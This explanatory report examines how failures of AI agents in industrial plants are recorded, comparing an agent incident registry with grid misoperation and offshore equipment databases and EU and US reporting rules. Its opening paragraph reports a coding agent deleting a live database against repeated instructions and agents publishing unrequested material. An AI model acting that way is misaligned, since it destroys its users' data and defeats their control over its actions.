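The 92 failures without an attacker are the most relevant to a plant. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Others involved robots, vehicles, or agents that published material nobody had asked for. None of the registry's 12 system categories is specific to industrial control.

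The share of recorded incidents that caused harm depends on who publishes, so the table's 38% (184 of 487) should not be read as the rate for all agent incidents. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the 75 records from one independent research site, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Researchers who look for security holes have a reason to publish what they find, but a plant that corrects its agent's diagnoses has little reason to tell anyone.

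Comparisons between autonomy modes have the same flaw. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap is weak evidence for approval mode because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, which by their nature rarely involve real harm, make up 23 of the 25 records in the approval group and 26 of the 59 in the autonomous group. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this mix across the whole registry, the shares were 41% and 45%, and the lower figure depends on very few records.

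Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate. If one vendor's agents appear in 20 records and another's in two, the first vendor may have worse agents, have a hundred times as many users, or disclose failures more readily. The registry also lacks much of the detail an engineer would need to fix a fault. It doesn't record the agent's tool access in any of the 487 cases, and in 390 of them it is unclear from the sources whether a safeguard worked.

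Kumar and colleagues state these limits and warn against using the registry to calculate failure rates or rank vendors. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They use the registry to find gaps in tests. They examined InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases, and found that every case involves an attacker who plants instructions, so an agent could pass all of them and still confuse two pumps without being attacked.

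Two collections that cover all kinds of AI have the same problem. The OECD's incident monitor lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards found in the news. It shows them as a share of all news about AI, so the share can fall simply because journalists write more about AI. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries between February and April 2026, but *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) notes that not all of them describe events from those three months.

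### Two industries that pool failure data

Calculating a failure rate requires someone to report uses as well as failures. Self-driving car companies in California report use in miles, and two industries more like industrial plants report it in other units. In North America, electricity companies report to NERC, the body responsible for the grid's reliability, on protection systems, the relays and related equipment that disconnect a faulty line or generator. Engineers call it a misoperation when such a system fails to act, acts too late or acts when it shouldn't. In the oil and gas industry, a group of companies called OREDA has pooled records of pumps, compressors and other equipment, mostly offshore, since the early 1980s.

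| | Grid protection | OREDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Registered grid, generator and distribution companies; compulsory in the US | Member companies, as a condition of membership |
| How often | Every quarter, even with nothing to report | In phases of about three years |
| Denominator | All operations of the protection systems, right or wrong | Calendar time or operating time |
| Confidentiality | Each company's submissions stay confidential; regional totals are public | Anonymised database for members; subscribers get part of it |
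| Result | Share of operations that went wrong | Failure rates by type of equipment, failure mode and severity |

#### Misoperations on the grid

NERC's *Misoperation Information Data Analysis System Data Reporting Instructions* (2023) require each company to submit its total number of operations and a form for each misoperation within 60 days of the end of the quarter. A company with no operations must confirm this, so that nobody mistakes a missing report for a quarter with no operations. Texas RE (2018), which collects the reports for most of Texas, treats them as confidential.

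The system produces the kind of figure that doesn't exist for industrial agents. In the western region, 53 of 1,223 operations (4.3%) in the last quarter of 2025 were misoperations, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. Bernhagen reports in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* that the rate in the region of MRO, which covers much of the central part of the continent, was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years.

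ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) shows that failure counts and failure rates can rank equipment differently. In its region, equipment at 138 kilovolts had the most misoperations but one of the lowest annual rates, between 4.4% and 9.7%. Equipment at 500 and 765 kilovolts had few misoperations, but its rates ranged from about 12% to 30% because it rarely had to operate. ReliabilityFirst is more concerned about the 138-kilovolt equipment, because reducing the number of misoperations there would help most.

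Misoperations in the region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. ReliabilityFirst believes that its quarterly reviews, in which engineers from the industry check each other's reports, helped. That is plausible, but companies were also replacing old relays, and there was no similar region without reviews for comparison.

Even in this well-organised system, the correction loop often fails. Companies sometimes find the cause of a misoperation but forget to update their report. Operators under pressure to restore power may switch equipment back on before anyone has diagnosed the problem, and the equipment then misoperates again. An engineer would make the same mistake by restarting a pump agent after an odd diagnosis without saving the trace.

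One of NERC's counting rules would need to change for agents. If the main relay fails but a backup on the same equipment disconnects the line, the event counts as a correct operation. This makes sense for measuring whether the grid was protected. But for an agent in approval mode, the same rule would count every error the engineer caught as a success, so the record would be no use for deciding whether the agent was ready for automatic mode.

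#### Equipment failures offshore

According to *OREDA* (1985), eight major oil companies used failure and repair records already in their own files to produce a handbook covering about 150 types of equipment. Plants that use agents could start in the same way, with the traces and corrected work orders they already store.

OREDA keeps one record for each piece of equipment, one for each failure and one for each maintenance task. A project manager checks the data before they enter the anonymised database. Companies that join later normally have to pay and contribute their own data to get access to the existing records. This gives a company a reason to contribute, since its competitors can't read its records for free.

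By 2019, the database held over 41,000 failures from 18,000 pieces of equipment, not counting undersea components, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *OREDA, SATODEV and DNV GL collaborate over reliability data*. That is about 2.3 failures per piece of equipment, but some pieces had been in use much longer than others, so analysts calculate a failure rate by dividing failures by time. In *Reliability data needs for functional safety analysis*, Isaksen (2022) lists the questions this raises, including whether to use calendar or operating time and what to do when failures don't depend on time. A standby pump that fails twice in a year and runs for only 500 hours has 0.23 failures per 1,000 calendar hours but 4 per 1,000 operating hours.

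An agent pool would have to work much faster. In OREDA's 2009 handbook, the data on 160 of the 212 pumps were collected before 2000. Old data are still useful for pumps, whose design changes slowly, but a supplier may replace an agent's language model every few months. By the time a three-year phase ended, most of its figures would describe versions no longer in use.

### What European law requires

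The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents, but that duty will probably not affect industrial agents before December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main requirements for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 in critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 in products such as lifts.

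The critical-infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component, for example in supplying electricity, gas or water. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. An agent that protects a town's water pumps might fall into the category, but one that drafts work orders for a factory's cooling pump presumably would not.

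artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duty to report serious incidents. The amended *Article 113* postpones only three sections of the Act, none of which contains this duty. However, one of them contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which industrial agents the duty could cover.

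The Act may not apply at all to agents already in use by December 2027. According to Legal 500, it will cover older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. The number of agents covered could depend on whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change.

Once the duty takes effect, it will produce incident reports but no data on how much the systems are used. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report events such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It would not have to report the needless replacement of a working bearing, or correct diagnoses. In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on how to interpret the duty (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A common form should at least make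 the reports easier to compare.

The Act's monitoring duty is a more promising source of failure rates. Providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, which could easily include demands, versions and minor failures. But the Act doesn't require them to count demands or operating hours, or to publish the results. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that providers no longer have to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans, so figures from different providers may not be comparable.

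The amendments took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, including the monitoring and incident-reporting duties. These requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery duties would have the same strengths and weaknesses as a source of failure data as those in the high-risk rules.

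### American reporting rules and NIST's draft method

NERC's system already collects exposure data, but it would miss most of what an agent might do in a power plant. It excludes SCADA control functions and generator, turbine and boiler controls. If an agent changed a turbine's set point and caused an unnecessary shutdown through the turbine's own controls, the event would not count as a misoperation. An agent's wrong setting in a protective relay probably would count, since incorrect settings are one of the most common reported causes. But companies would need an extra field to show that an agent had chosen the setting.

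The US Department of Energy also collects reports of emergencies and disturbances in the electricity supply, on a form called DOE-417. It uses them to monitor emergencies and investigate serious or repeated problems. The reports describe incidents and do not record how often an agent or any other control system worked correctly.

In 2026, NIST took a different approach with TEVV-Athlon, a draft method for evaluating AI systems (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). As Pan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators state their objectives, build an evaluation that fits the context, apply the measurements and then question the resulting evidence. For the pump agent, the objective might be fewer than one wrong diagnosis in 200 demands. Evaluators could test the agent on the plant's own recorded faults, and in the last stage they might find that half of those faults came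 from the same pump.

The method would help a plant design a better test, but it would produce exposure data only if the evaluators chose to measure the agent in service and counted its demands. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, which Pan and colleagues also recommend, includes monitoring after deployment but leaves the same choice to the organisation. Neither document requires a plant to share its figures.
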